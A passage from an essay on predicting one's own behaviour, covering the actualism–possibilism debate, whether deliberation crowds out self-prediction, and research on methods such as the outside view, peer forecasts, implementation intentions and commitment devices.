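Philosophers usually discuss this problem through the example of Professor Procrastinate. In *Oughts, options, and actualism*, Jackson and Pargetter (1986) imagine a professor who is the best person to review a new book. He could write the review, but if he agreed to, he would put it off and never write it. If he declines, someone less suitable will review the book. Holly Smith published the original version in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019).

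Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing is worth 0. If he thinks he has a 30% chance of writing it after accepting, then accepting is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, and declining is better. He should accept only if his chance is above 50%. But he could accept and then write the review, which would be better than declining.

### What he would do and what he could do

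Actualists judge each option by what would happen if the person took it, including what she would do later. They think Procrastinate ought to decline, because if he accepted, he wouldn't write. Possibilists think a person ought to do whatever is part of the best course she could follow over the rest of her life. Procrastinate's best course is to accept and write, which he can do, so they think he ought to accept.

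The two sides disagree about whether his future laziness should count when he works out his duties, even when they agree about everything he could do and would do. Most participants in the debate assume for simplicity that there is a definite fact about what he would do. A person who has only a forecast can instead weight the outcomes by their probabilities, as in the calculation above, and Jackson later defended a view of this kind. A sophisticated agent, who foresees her own present bias, plans in the same way.

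The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst outcome. If Procrastinate accepts because he ought to accept and write, but then doesn't write, the book gets no review. Even if that outcome had a value of −1,000 instead of 0, possibilists would still say that Procrastinate ought to accept, because he could accept and write. Possibilists reply that he also has a conditional duty to decline, given that he won't write.

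A friend who knew Procrastinate would presumably tell him to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, argues that the best advice is sometimes false. If hundreds of lives depend on a child turning right, and the child always does the opposite of what you say, you should tell him to turn left. This may explain the friend's advice, but it doesn't help Procrastinate much, since he is advising himself.

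Christopher Woodard adds an example in which only the person's own interests are at stake. Smith is afraid of flying and wouldn't board the plane even if she bought a ticket. Buying one seems foolish, even though she could board. Woodard argues that if her expected failure affects what she should do here, it should affect moral duties too. A possibilist can answer that she ought to buy the ticket and board, but that sounds more like criticism of her than advice.

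Actualists face the opposite objection, that their view lets people escape duties by having bad characters. Procrastinate gets out of a tedious job because he is the sort of person who wouldn't do it. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could easily kill nobody, but a simple actualist has to say he ought to kill the one today.

Possibilism can also be too lenient. Suppose Andy could play video games tonight and give money to charity tomorrow, but will give only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which he would find tedious. A possibilist has to allow the video games, because Andy could play them and still give, which would be just as good. Similarly, a possibilist might tell our writer that she needn't bother with a reminder, since she could finish just as well without one.

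Jackson and Pargetter accept that Procrastinate ought to decline and also that he ought to accept and write. He can't do both, but *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post, quotes their argument that he can still do everything he ought. His duty to decline depends on the fact that he wouldn't write the review if he accepted, so if he did accept and write it, he would have had no such duty. But their view still implies that he ought to accept and write even though he ought not to accept. It also doesn't settle which duty he should consider when he answers the invitation.

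### What a decision now can secure

Securitists take a position between the two. They count a course of action as open to someone only if she can secure it, meaning she could form an intention now that would lead her to carry it out. Cohen and Timmerman define "securable" in roughly this way in *Probabilism*.

We can imagine two versions of Procrastinate. The first would fail to write the review however firmly he resolved today to write it. The second would also fail to write it if he accepted, but only because he would accept with no intention of writing it. If the second version decided today to accept and write, he would do both.

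| | Would fail whatever he decided today | Would write if he decided today to write |
|---|---|---|
| Simple actualism | Decline | Decline |
| Possibilism | Accept and write | Accept and write |
| Securitism | Decline | Accept and write |

The securitist's answers seem right for both men. The first can't solve his problem just by making up his mind, whereas the second could change his intention this minute, so he can't use it as an excuse. Critics reply that securitists still excuse people whose faults are bad enough to defeat any intention they could form now. In *Moral Obligations*, Timmerman and Cohen (2016) try to keep the advantages of both original views by distinguishing two kinds of moral "ought".

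Our writer doesn't fit either column, because deciding on Monday to finish by Friday doesn't secure that result. She succeeds about three times in ten. A natural way to extend the securitist's idea is to use her chance of finishing if she sincerely decides now to finish. If she is thinking of accepting the second article half-heartedly, her chance may be only 10%, but she can't use that figure as a reason to decline, since she could decide to take the work seriously.

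### Predicting a choice while making it

Some philosophers think that a person can't assign any probability to an act while she is deciding whether to do it. The view's best-known defenders, Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, put it as "deliberation crowds out prediction". A weaker version is that she can't be *certain* what she'll choose.

One argument for the strong version starts from the idea that probabilities are betting rates. If someone would pay up to $45 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, she gives rain a 45% chance. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, explains why Spohn thinks this breaks down for one's own choices. Suppose that at nine on Tuesday the writer is choosing between writing and a walk, and the walk is worth $4 more to her. Two people offer her bets:

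- The first sells a ticket for $10 that pays $15 if she writes. The gain of $5 is more than $4, so she buys the ticket and writes.
- The second sells a ticket for $4 that pays $6 if she writes. The gain is only $2, so she refuses and goes for her walk.

Both tickets cost two-thirds of what they pay, so she would treat them alike if she had a betting rate for writing. But she cares only about the size of the gain. She therefore has no betting rate for writing and, if probabilities are betting rates, assigns no probability to it.

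Levi argues differently. Suppose she would rather write than walk. She would lose nothing by paying $10 for a ticket that pays $10 if she writes, because she can buy the ticket and then write. That makes her betting rate 1 for writing and 0 for walking. But Levi thinks an act isn't a real option for someone who is certain she won't do it. Walking would therefore not be an option, nor would any other choice worse than the best one, so principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi concludes that she can't have probabilities for her options.

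Rabinowicz replies that Spohn's argument works only if the writer is certain she'll write once she has bought the ticket. If she might buy it and go for a walk anyway, she could lose her $10, so the odds matter again. He answers Levi with the example of a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle. The driver may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he doubts he'll change lanes. Similarly, the writer may be willing to take a ticket and write without being willing to take the ticket by itself.

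He grants that bets can't measure these probabilities in the usual way, because a bet on her own choice gives her a new reason to choose that way. But this doesn't show that she has no such probabilities, just as a thermometer that heats the water doesn't show that the water had no temperature. Rabinowicz describes a bet that might avoid the problem. She agrees to trade a ticket at a set price with no idea whether she'll have to buy it or sell it, so the bet gives her no reason to write or to walk. He admits that people are rarely that uncertain.

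Spohn also has a simpler argument, that these probabilities are useless to the person choosing. Suppose you're in bed and think you'll probably stay there. That isn't a reason to stay. If you took it as a reason to get up and decided to do so, you would no longer be likely to stay in bed, and your reason would disappear. This seems right, but a probability can exist without being a reason for anything. Rabinowicz also finds small uses for these probabilities, such as not wasting time thinking about an unattractive option you're very unlikely to choose.

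Other philosophers agree with him. Hájek's 2016 paper *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* rejects the main arguments for the thesis, including those about agency and betting, and suggests many roles for these probabilities. In Vavova's summary, Hájek thinks the thesis conflicts with mainstream epistemology and decision theory and has absurd consequences. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) lists James Joyce on the same side. But Joyce thinks that someone who regards herself as free to choose needn't base these probabilities on her record, which gives Levi much of what he wanted. Levi stood by his view in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, a reply to Rabinowicz.

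Even if Levi is right, Procrastinate can still use his forecast, because Levi thinks a person can predict her own later choices just as she predicts other people's. Procrastinate is deciding today whether to accept, and his 30% forecast is about whether he'll write some weeks from now.

### When the forecast and the decision agree

Hieronymi begins her 2026 draft with what she calls happy cases, in which people predict that they'll do what they have good reason to do. For example, someone may be certain that she'll marry her partner, for the same reasons that her best friend is certain of it. She can still decide to marry him, and it would be strange if her certainty prevented her from deciding.

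One might object that she is certain only because she has already decided. Hieronymi therefore considers a woman who is thinking about adopting a child. Her best friend is sure she will, and she trusts her friend's judgement, but she doesn't yet see the reasons for adopting as her friend expects her to. She can keep thinking about it without doubting the prediction. As the reasons become clearer, she may only become more impressed by how well her friend knows her. If this is possible, even the weaker version of Levi's claim is false.

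Hieronymi explains this by separating what is certain from what one's decisions can't affect. Suppose a person has a 30% chance of developing an illness, and nothing she does will change it. The outcome is uncertain, but she can only plan around the risk. The marriage is certain, but it depends on her decision. Our writer also has a 30% chance, but it is partly a record of her own choices, so she shouldn't think of it as she would the risk of illness.

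On this view, Procrastinate isn't making a mistake by predicting his own conduct. A whistle-blower may decide to testify partly because she is confident that she'll stick to her story, and this doesn't seem evasive. If evidence that one is reliable can be a reason to begin something, evidence that one is unreliable can be a reason not to. Procrastinate's trouble is that he doesn't expect to do what he thinks he should, and he can't count on his later self to agree with him.

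Hieronymi thinks he should first look for a way to make himself write, such as a side bet that would make failure expensive. If the bet raised his chance to 60%, accepting would be worth 6, and he should accept if the bet costs him less than 1 on average. If he can't find anything that works, he should decline. Relying only on a firmer resolution would be irresponsible, because other people would suffer if he failed.

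In a note, she borrows an idea from the philosopher Tyler Burge and suggests that we have a default entitlement to rely on our own agency, so we don't have to check our records before every decision. Until events show us to be wrong, we can go directly from our reasons for doing something to deciding to do it, and so to expecting that we will. Someone who decides to buy milk on the way home doesn't first need evidence that they generally buy the milk they decide to buy.

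This seems a good description of ordinary decisions, and something like it may be unavoidable. If a person needed evidence of her reliability before making any decision, she would also need it before deciding to look for the evidence. But Hieronymi doesn't say how much failure it takes to lose the entitlement. The amount presumably varies with the kind of action. Missing seven Fridays out of ten gives the writer good reason not to take meeting her next deadline for granted, but it doesn't give her reason to doubt that she'll open a file when she decides to.

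### Coping with a failure or taking advantage of it

White (2021), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, imagines a friend who has just come into a lot of money. You ask what he'll do with it, and he says he'll probably gamble it away at the races. You suggest saving it or repairing his house. He agrees that this would be better, but says he was telling you what he *will* do, not what he should do, and that anyone who knows him would say the same.

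White thinks the friend is evading responsibility by speculating about what he will do instead of deciding what to do. But White allows that people may sometimes be right to plan around their expected failures. Suppose it would be best to call your mother on Mother's Day and be kind to her, but you know from experience that you'll probably say something cruel once she is on the phone. White thinks it may be right to send an email instead, even though you could call and be kind.

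Marušić would say that by predicting your cruelty you treat it as if it weren't up to you. White disagrees. You admit that you can't settle today how you'll behave during the call, because you suspect you would abandon any resolution you made now. But you can still accept that your words on the phone would be your own choice and your own fault.

Expected value alone doesn't separate good uses of self-prediction from bad ones. In White's next example, Pierre's friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal this one eventually, so he decides to reveal it now, while it will make him popular. Suppose keeping the secret forever is worth 10, telling it now is worth 2, and telling it later is worth 0. If he has a 10% chance of keeping it forever, trying to keep it has an expected value of 1, which is less than the value of telling it now. But if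 he tells it now, he seems to be betraying his friend and using his own weakness as the excuse.

White argues that the benefits of gossip were never good enough reasons to betray a friend, and Pierre's poor record doesn't make them any better. But you send the email to avoid hurting your mother, which is also a reason to make the ideal phone call. White proposes an "anti-opportunism constraint," under which a person who settles for second best because she expects to fail can't count any benefit she would have had to give up if she could rely on herself.

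White's rule can change what Procrastinate should do. Suppose 2 of the 5 units he gets by declining come from the book getting an adequate review, and the other 3 come from a fee for an easier job that he can take only if he declines. Accepting is still worth 3 on average. If he counts everything, he should decline, since 5 is more than 3. Under White's rule he must leave out the fee, because a reliable reviewer would have given it up to write the review. Declining is then worth only 2, so he shouldn't decline.

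This answer is easy to accept because the book's author also does better on average if Procrastinate takes the job. The rule is harder to accept when nobody gains by it. White thinks it would still be wrong for Pierre to reveal the secret now to cheer up someone who is unhappy. If Pierre is right that he'll reveal it anyway, his restraint only delays the betrayal and leaves that person unhappy. White acknowledges that the rule has no effect if all reasons come from a single value, such as total happiness. He finds that view implausible, but anyone who holds it would have no reason to object to Pierre's calculation.

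White does allow Pierre to reveal the secret now if he would otherwise reveal it later, when it would harm his friend more. Hieronymi agrees, and takes this to show that using one's weakness as a reason isn't always bad. She puts the rule slightly differently, saying that a person choosing a second-best plan should still be guided by the reasons they would want to act on if they could count on themselves.

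White's rule doesn't cover a third example of his, in which Patty is giving up smoking but keeps a nearly full pack of cigarettes because she'll probably start again, and a new pack would cost her $10. Saving $10 is compatible with quitting for good, so she isn't being opportunistic in his sense. But the pack makes it easier for her to start again. Suppose she has an 80% chance of relapsing and quitting is worth $10,000 to her. Throwing the pack away costs her $8 on average, so it's worthwhile if it raises her chance of quitting by more than 0.08 percentage points.

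That may be all that is wrong with her reasoning. White isn't sure, but he is inclined to think that someone pursuing a difficult goal should look for the plan most likely to succeed before she tries to reduce what she would lose by failing. She could reasonably keep an expensive ashtray, because throwing it away wouldn't help her quit.

### Monday's choice and Thursday's

Whether to plan around an expected failure depends largely on whether the person can still prevent it by deciding now. White thinks that what someone has most reason to do now can't depend on what she is willing to do now. The philosopher David Enoch points out that if you ought to save a drowning child, "I'm not going to" is not an adequate reply. But what she has reason to do now may depend on what she'll be willing to do later, because deciding today may not settle that.

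The gambler can put his money into savings this afternoon. Forecasting whether he'll do so can't help him, because that is exactly what he has to decide. But today's decision may no longer affect what he does on Saturday, so if he expects to take the money out again then, he has a good reason to choose an account that he can't empty at the weekend.

There is no sharp line between the two kinds of failure. The writer nearly always opens a file at nine if she decides to at nine, but she is less reliable when she decides on Monday to write on Thursday. From her record, she can estimate roughly how long her decisions last, and so how much of the week she can settle in advance. Even a decision that will probably fail can be worth making. White imagines a criminal outside a police station who expects that if he goes in to confess, he'll walk out again without saying anything. Confessing may be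 so important that he should go in anyway.

The same failure can also change from one kind to the other as time passes. On Monday, whether the writer works on Thursday is up to her later self. If the second article has the same values as Procrastinate's review, accepting it is worth 3, given her 30% chance of writing it, and declining it is worth 5, so she should let the other writer have it. If she accepts anyway and can still finish in time on Thursday morning, writing is then worth 10 and not writing is worth 0. She should no longer count the 30%, because she is now making the choice she was trying to predict. If she thinks "I knew I wouldn't do it" and goes for a walk, she is making the gambler's mistake.

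Hieronymi considers someone who has reached this point without finding any way to avoid the temptation she predicted. She still has to decide what to do, because she can't make the choice by predicting it. If she gives in, she shows ordinary weakness of will, and being predictable doesn't make it more puzzling. On Thursday, a forecast is still useful to the writer for things she can't decide, such as whether a source will ring back, and to her editor, who has to fill the page whatever she chooses.

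## Methods for making self-forecasts more accurate

A person can close the gap between what she forecasts and what she does by correcting the forecast or by changing what she does. For example, a writer could lower her estimated chance of finishing from 90% to 30%, or keep it at 90% and pay a colleague to sit beside her until she finishes. Either change would improve her Brier score, so a better score alone doesn't show that she knows herself any better.

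### Taking the outside view

To take the outside view, the writer chooses a class of similar attempts, works out how often they succeeded, and adjusts that figure only for a strong reason. An essay on the website Read the Sequences advises against thinking about what makes the current project special. The outside view corrects for the inside view, a forecast based on the details of the project, which seldom allows for setbacks such as a cold or a cancelled interview.

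In *Self-Prediction* (1986), Osberg and Shrauger ran four studies of the information people use to predict their own behavior. They sorted this information into five categories and tested which ones led to accurate predictions. People predicted more accurately when they considered their personal base rate, meaning how often they had done the same thing before. But they also have to apply that history to the task at hand, as Buehler's computer experiment showed.

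People may also misremember their own record. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas) describes a rival explanation of the planning fallacy, in which people consult the past but misremember how long things took. Economists have found that people who overstate how often they used to go to the gym are less aware of their own inconsistency. The writer should therefore count her Fridays from her emails to the editor rather than from memory.

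The harder problem is choosing the class. Suppose this week's article needs interviews, and that she and her editor can think of four sensible comparisons:

| Comparison class | Deadlines met | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Her last ten articles | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Those that needed interviews | 1 of 6 | 17% |
| Those she had drafted by Wednesday night | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Articles by all the editor's freelancers | 160 of 200 | 80% |

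The freelancers provide the most data, but most of them are more punctual than she is. She can't use the drafted articles until Wednesday. The interview articles are most like this one, but there are only six. A reasonable compromise is to start with those six and add a few imaginary weeks at her overall rate. With four such weeks, she has 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 successes in 10, or 22%. With ten, she has 4 in 16, or 25%. How many to add is a matter of judgement, but here it hardly affects the estimate.

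A person who wants a high number can also look for a flattering class. Suppose the writer checks twenty features of her past weeks, such as the weather or which café she worked in. Each was true of four weeks, and none had anything to do with finishing. The chance that any given four weeks happen to include all three of her successes is 1 in 30, so there is nearly an even chance that at least one of the twenty will show her a 75% success rate. She can protect herself by choosing the class before she counts. (A draft on Wednesday is a better candidate than the weather, because it's obvious why it would help.)

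The outside view helps least when someone is doing something for the first time. She then has to use other people's records, as the smoker uses the statistics on smokers, and decide how much she resembles those people.

### Asking someone who knows the record

Another method is to tell a friend or colleague how similar past attempts went and ask how likely the current one is to succeed. This addresses the habit of giving one's hopes and intentions too much weight.

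In 2012 Helzer and Dunning published three studies comparing people's predictions of their own performance with predictions made by peers. The online post *Others' predictions of your performance are usually more accurate* describes how they asked Cornell undergraduates to predict their next exam grade, and asked an anonymous peer to predict it from very little information about the student's earlier performance. Both sets of predictions correlated equally well with the results, but the students' own predictions were too high, while the peers' mostly weren't.

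Helzer and Dunning found that students relied more on the score they were aiming for, while peers relied more on past achievement, which explained why the peers were less optimistic. The same people rated past behaviour as the better guide to somebody else, but thought that anyone predicting them would do better to know what they aspired to.

Peers need little information to predict what a person will do. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports a study in which strangers who knew five facts about a person's view of an election predicted whether that person would vote almost as well as the person did (a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.51 for self-predictions). When an action matters to someone, peers who know that person well can predict it better than the person can. *Why we're better at predicting other people's behaviour than our own* (Jarrett,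 2012) describes three studies by Balcetis and Dunning that suggest one reason, which is that people allowed for circumstances when predicting others' behaviour but ignored them when predicting their own.

People also underestimate their own present bias when they face unpleasant work. Fedyk (2024), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, estimated that participants multiplied future costs and rewards by 0.82. They expected other people to use 0.87, which is nearly right, and themselves to use 1.03, which means no present bias. Augenblick and Rabin had earlier estimated, in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, that people understand only 9% to 18% of their own present bias.

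People aren't always this naive. In a more recent online experiment, participants took on 14% fewer tasks when they had to do them the same day, and had predicted they would take on 10% fewer. They had to predict only a day or two ahead, compared with a week or more in the earlier work. The analysis included only 80 people, so this is far from settled, but a second opinion may be more useful when people are predicting further ahead.

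The post about Helzer and Dunning's work recommends asking a nearby friend for a forecast. This is a good way to remove optimism, but the friend can still be wrong, as Buehler's observers showed. A writer, for example, may still judge better than her editor which weeks will go well, so it makes sense to combine their forecasts. Suppose she gives herself a 90% chance of finishing in weeks that look promising and 70% in the rest, and half of the weeks look promising. Her average forecast is 80%, but her editor thinks she finishes about 35% of the time. She can subtract the 45-point difference from each of her forecasts, which leaves 45% for the promising weeks and 25% for the others.

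### Asking for the ideal first

Tanner and Carlson's method takes about ten seconds. The forecaster first answers "In an ideal world, when would you finish?" and then "When will you finish?"

Tanner and Carlson (2009), in *Unrealistically Optimistic Consumers*, propose that people predict their own behaviour by first assuming they will behave ideally, then looking mainly for evidence that supports this assumption. If so, people asked for an ordinary prediction should give much the same answer as people asked to assume ideal conditions, and in their experiments they did. But people who first predict what they would do under ideal conditions are reminded that real conditions are different, so they should test a more realistic hypothesis when then asked for an ordinary prediction.

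Duke University's press release *Second, more realistic estimate can reduce planning and purchasing errors* (2009) reports that people planned to exercise 4.48 times in two weeks but later reported exercising 3.38 times. Those who were first asked how often they would ideally exercise then gave significantly more realistic estimates. Tanner's 2008 dissertation describes ten studies in which estimates made after an ideal one were closer to people's past behavior and better predicted what they did next. People who made these estimates were also less willing to pay high prices for products such as treadmills.

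This method's success is a little surprising, because anchoring should keep the second estimate close to the very hopeful first one. And the Ontario researchers found that reminding people of obstacles didn't lower their forecasts. Perhaps asking for the ideal outcome first works differently, by letting people express their hopes separately from their forecast. Someone who has already told her editor "Wednesday, ideally" can say "Saturday, probably" without seeming to lack ambition.

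Carlson's claim in the press release that we now know how to fix the problem of late projects goes too far. In the dissertation, the effect depended on people's expertise and decisiveness, and the exercise figures are self-reported. The method is free to try, but it needs independent tests because all of this work comes from the same small team.

### Breaking a task into parts

People who forget some of the steps in a task will underestimate how long it takes. The obvious remedy is to list the steps before estimating, which Kruger and Evans tested in 2004. In one study, they asked people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping, and those who first listed everyone they planned to buy for gave longer estimates. Moher, in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, summarises their work as showing that such lists reduce the planning fallacy.

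Later research suggests that the effect of listing a task's steps depends on which steps are listed. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 students at the University of Trento how long they would take to format a dictionary entry. Students who read that the job included adding italics and boldface, which is quick, gave shorter estimates than students who read no list. Those who read that it included inserting special phonetic characters, which is slow, gave the longest estimates.

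The position of a step mattered too. Another 101 students imagined that they had just come back from jogging and had to get ready for a date. They estimated that getting ready would take longer if the question mentioned an early step, taking off their jogging clothes, than if it mentioned a late one, putting on the clothes they had chosen. Undressing takes about four minutes, too little to explain the difference. Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that people start from the step they read about and imagine later steps in more detail than earlier ones. Mentioning steps that people would have thought of anyway did not change the estimates.

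If a writer's list is "check the quotations, write the headline, send it", she may become *more* optimistic. She should list the slow parts, starting with whatever she has to do first.

Even a good list of steps may not make a forecast more accurate. Huang (2021) found no reduction in the planning fallacy when online workers broke up a to-do list. Carney (2023) found that lists lengthened estimates only under aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance rather than a lack of knowledge, and had yet to test whether they made the estimates more accurate. The students in Trento never did the formatting or went on the date, so their longer estimates can't be checked against actual times. Lists of steps also leave out unexpected delays, such as a source who doesn't call back.

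### Keeping score

A person can also record and score predictions about her own actions, as weather forecasters do for rain. Before starting, she writes down what she'll do, by when, what will count as having done it, and how likely she thinks she is to do it. Afterwards she writes 1 beside the entry if she did it and 0 if she didn't. Once she has enough entries, she can check her calibration, for example by seeing whether she did about 70% of the things she gave a 70% chance.

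Writing down in advance exactly what counts as success makes it harder to reinterpret a failure. If a writer notes on Monday that her editor must have the article by six o'clock on Friday, "basically done by Friday" doesn't count as a success. Giving probabilities also records how uncertain she is, which a plain prediction leaves out. Coutts and Toussaert (2025) criticise much of the research on self-control for making people give a single answer, such as the number of tasks they'll do, as if they had no doubts about it. Someone who falls short of the number she gave may have known at the time that she might.

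A useful record takes time to build up. If the writer gives herself a 70% chance of finishing an article on each of ten Fridays and finishes on five, she may be overconfident, but a perfectly calibrated person would do that badly about 15% of the time. If she makes twenty such forecasts and nine come true, that chance is under 2%. She could collect entries faster by forecasting small things, such as whether she'll open the file by nine o'clock, though being calibrated about those wouldn't guarantee that she is calibrated about finishing articles.

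Some evidence suggests that people forecast better when they expect their predictions to be tested soon. Armor and Sackett, in *Accuracy, Error, and Bias in Predictions for Real Versus Hypothetical Events*, found that people who expected to do a task predicted their performance very accurately, while those who didn't were far too optimistic. But Buehler's students expected to finish their theses, and their predictions were still off by three weeks on average. Expecting a test may improve forecasts more for a laboratory task on the same day than for a project that takes a month.

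People who forecast their own behavior in public report that the forecast can also change what they do. Beeminder's *The Theory And Practice Of Predicting One's Own Behavior* gives the example of someone who says she is 75% likely to keep up her language practice all year, and becomes 90% likely to do so because she said it. Beeminder, a company that charges people money when they fall behind on their goals, began with something close to a betting market. In the summer of 2010, its two founders each promised to pay $2,000 if they failed at any of a list of fitness and work goals, and auctioned the right to receive the money. Two buyers paid $65 each, implying a 3.25% chance of failure, and both founders succeeded.

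As Beeminder says, their chances would have been much lower without the money at stake. The buyers were therefore forecasting how two people would behave under threat of losing $2,000, not how they would have behaved otherwise. A few successes among enthusiasts are also weak evidence, and the company has an interest in the idea. If the writer wants a record of how she ordinarily behaves, she should probably write her forecasts down and keep them to herself.

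### The trouble with paying for accuracy

If people forecast carelessly, it seems natural to pay them for being right. Suppose the editor pays the writer R times one minus her Brier score. If she states a probability p that she'll finish, she gets R(1 − (1 − p)²) if she does and R(1 − p²) if she doesn't. The difference is what she gains by finishing:

R(1 − (1 − p)²) − R(1 − p²) = R(2p − 1).

With a reward of $100, her choices look like this:

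| She states | Paid if she finishes | Paid if she misses | Gain from finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $19 | $99 | −$80 |
| 0.3 | $51 | $91 | −$40 |
| 0.5 | $75 | $75 | $0 |
| 0.9 | $99 | $19 | $80 |

If she forecasts a 90% chance of finishing on time, the editor is paying her $80 to finish, but if she gives an honest forecast of 30%, he is paying her $40 to miss her deadline. He wanted to learn what she would do, but his payment also gives her a new reason to meet the deadline or miss it.

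He can make the reward smaller to reduce her gain from missing the deadline after an honest forecast, but this weakens her reason to be honest in the same proportion. Cutting R from $100 to $10 lowers that gain from $40 to $4. If her true chance of meeting the deadline stays at 30% whatever she says, then saying 90% costs her 0.6² × R on average, which falls from $36 to $3.60.

A cleverer scoring formula cannot solve the problem either. Under any rule that makes honesty the best policy for someone whose conduct is fixed, a forecaster gains more by finishing if she has stated a higher probability. For any given statement, her average earnings plotted against her true chance of finishing form a straight line, whose slope is how much more she earns by finishing than by not finishing. Stating "90%" must earn more on average than stating "30%" when her true chance is 90%, and less when it is 30%,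 so the line for "90%" must be steeper.

The editor can make sure she never earns more by failing to finish by adding a flat $100 for a finished article, whatever she forecast. Her gain from finishing is then $200 × p, where p is her forecast. If she honestly forecasts 30%, she earns $60 more by finishing. But a forecast of 90% raises that to $180, so she may still forecast high to motivate herself.

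Researchers who pay for accurate predictions face the same problem, and mostly pay very little. In the online experiment with one-day gaps, participants made 15 predictions about how many jobs they would choose to do. The researchers picked one at random and paid 20 pence if it was within two jobs of the actual number, so an accurate prediction was worth about 1.3 pence on average, while wages were 1 to 9 pence a job. They worried that with a larger bonus people could use their predictions to commit themselves to working, and that a smaller one would make them careless. About 87% of the predictions were close enough to qualify. The researchers also didn't remind people of their predictions before they chose, as Augenblick and Rabin had done, in case a reminder made them try to be consistent.

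Small payments can change the behaviour being forecast. Some economists have measured people's forecasts of their gym attendance with contracts that pay a little for each visit. These contracts are worth more to someone who expects to go often. Attendance rose while people held the contracts, even at $1 a visit, and rose further with larger payments.

Explaining the payments can also do harm. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson studied a popular rule that gives people the best chance of winning a prize if they report their beliefs honestly. Telling people how the incentives worked made their reports less truthful. An editor who wants an honest forecast from a writer might do better to just ask for one and pay her only for the article.

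### Making the forecast come true

The remaining methods leave the forecast alone and try to raise the chance of success.

An implementation intention, or if-then plan, specifies a situation and what one will do in it. Our writer could adopt an example from *Setting one's mind on action* (Gollwitzer, 2015) and plan that whenever she sits down at her computer, she will immediately continue her manuscript. The plan links a cue to a response, so she doesn't have to decide again each morning. This helps people who forget to start or keep putting it off, but not someone who works every day and has misjudged how long articles take.

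According to Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011), a meta-analysis of 94 studies with over 8,000 participants found that these plans had an average effect of d = 0.65 on reaching goals, a figure Gollwitzer later gave as 0.61. So many reviews followed that Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2020) carried out a meta-analysis of meta-analyses in *Changing behavior using the model of action phases*. A 2024 analysis that pooled 642 tests found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better when people put them in if-then form, rehearsed them and were highly motivated to reach the goal. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, by Breitwieser and colleagues, also found that the plans work, but with large differences between studies.

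For an action with a 30% chance of success, effects of 0.27 and 0.66 would raise the chance to about 41% and 59%. Someone who writes down a plan shouldn't count on either increase. *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions* reports a field experiment in which some gym members wrote down the days and times they planned to exercise over the next two weeks, while others recorded when they had exercised in the previous two. According to the Gazette's newspaper column *Finger pushing*, the gym's check-in records showed that the planners went 2.3 times on average and the others 2.6 times, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimate was precise enough to conclude that planning was unlikely to have had a worthwhile benefit for these members.

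Those gym plans were timetables without the if-then wording that seems to help, and recording past visits may have encouraged the comparison group. But most members believed that planning would help them, and they took it seriously. If a plan makes the writer more confident but doesn't work, her forecast becomes less accurate.

In mental contrasting, Oettingen's remedy for idle daydreams, a writer would picture her finished article and then the inner obstacle most likely to prevent it, such as her habit of reading the news until eleven. People often add an if-then plan for that obstacle, such as "If I open the news before noon, I'll close it and write one sentence." Adding the plan makes it hard to tell how much of any benefit comes from the contrasting.

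In Oettingen's theory, mental contrasting makes people commit more firmly to a goal when they expect to succeed and give it up when they don't, so it works best for people whose expectations are already about right. A writer who wrongly thinks she has a 90% chance of success would commit to a project she ought to drop. Even a writer who accurately puts her chance at 30% might drop a project that was still worth attempting.

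A commitment device uses outside pressure. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in *Commitment Devices*, define it as any arrangement a person enters into to make it easier to fulfil her own plans. For example, a writer might promise to pay a friend $50 if she misses her Friday deadline. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson conclude from a growing body of evidence that such devices can change behaviour.

Whether someone should pledge to forfeit $50 if she doesn't finish a task depends on her forecast of how likely she is to finish with the pledge in place. Suppose finishing is worth $100 to her after allowing for the effort, and the pledge would raise her chance from 30% to 50%. She would gain $20 on average from finishing more often but lose $25 on average in penalties, so she shouldn't sign. If the pledge would raise her chance to 60%, she would gain $30 and lose $20, so she should sign. But if her chance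 with the pledge is really 50% and she believes it is 95%, she will expect to lose only $2.50 in penalties and will sign a contract that makes her worse off.

This seems to have happened to many savers at a bank in the Philippines, whom John studied in *When Commitment Fails*. They could sign a contract that fined them if they stopped making regular deposits. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do You Know Your Future Self?* reports that people offered commitments saved more on average, but that 55% of those who signed up defaulted and lost one or two days' wages. None of the characteristics the researchers measured predicted who would default. The defaulters had apparently overestimated their self-control or underestimated how hard saving would be. John also reviewed other studies of commitment devices, many of which had similar failure rates.

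Signing such a contract may not show that a person knows her own weaknesses. In an experiment with over 1,200 members of a fitness centre, many accepted contracts that rewarded them for going more often, many accepted contracts that rewarded them for going *less* often, and people who took one kind were more likely to take the other. A single temptation can't explain both choices. Members who were more aware of their self-control problems were, if anything, less likely to sign.

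Beeminder is more relaxed about failure. It tells its users that they'll inevitably fall behind sometimes, and that the occasional charge is a fair price for the motivation they get the rest of the time. That is reasonable if the charge is small and users expect to pay it, but the Philippine savers presumably didn't expect to pay theirs.

A pledge or a plan also makes the writer's old record less relevant, because she made those ten attempts without it. She needs a new comparison class, which will have very few cases at first. Suppose she pledges $50 every week for ten weeks and meets five of the deadlines. If she counts her old 30% success rate as four more weeks with 1.2 successes, she has 6.2 successes in 14 weeks. She should then estimate a chance of about 44% that she will finish next Friday with $50 at stake.

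## Keeping the plan separate from the forecast

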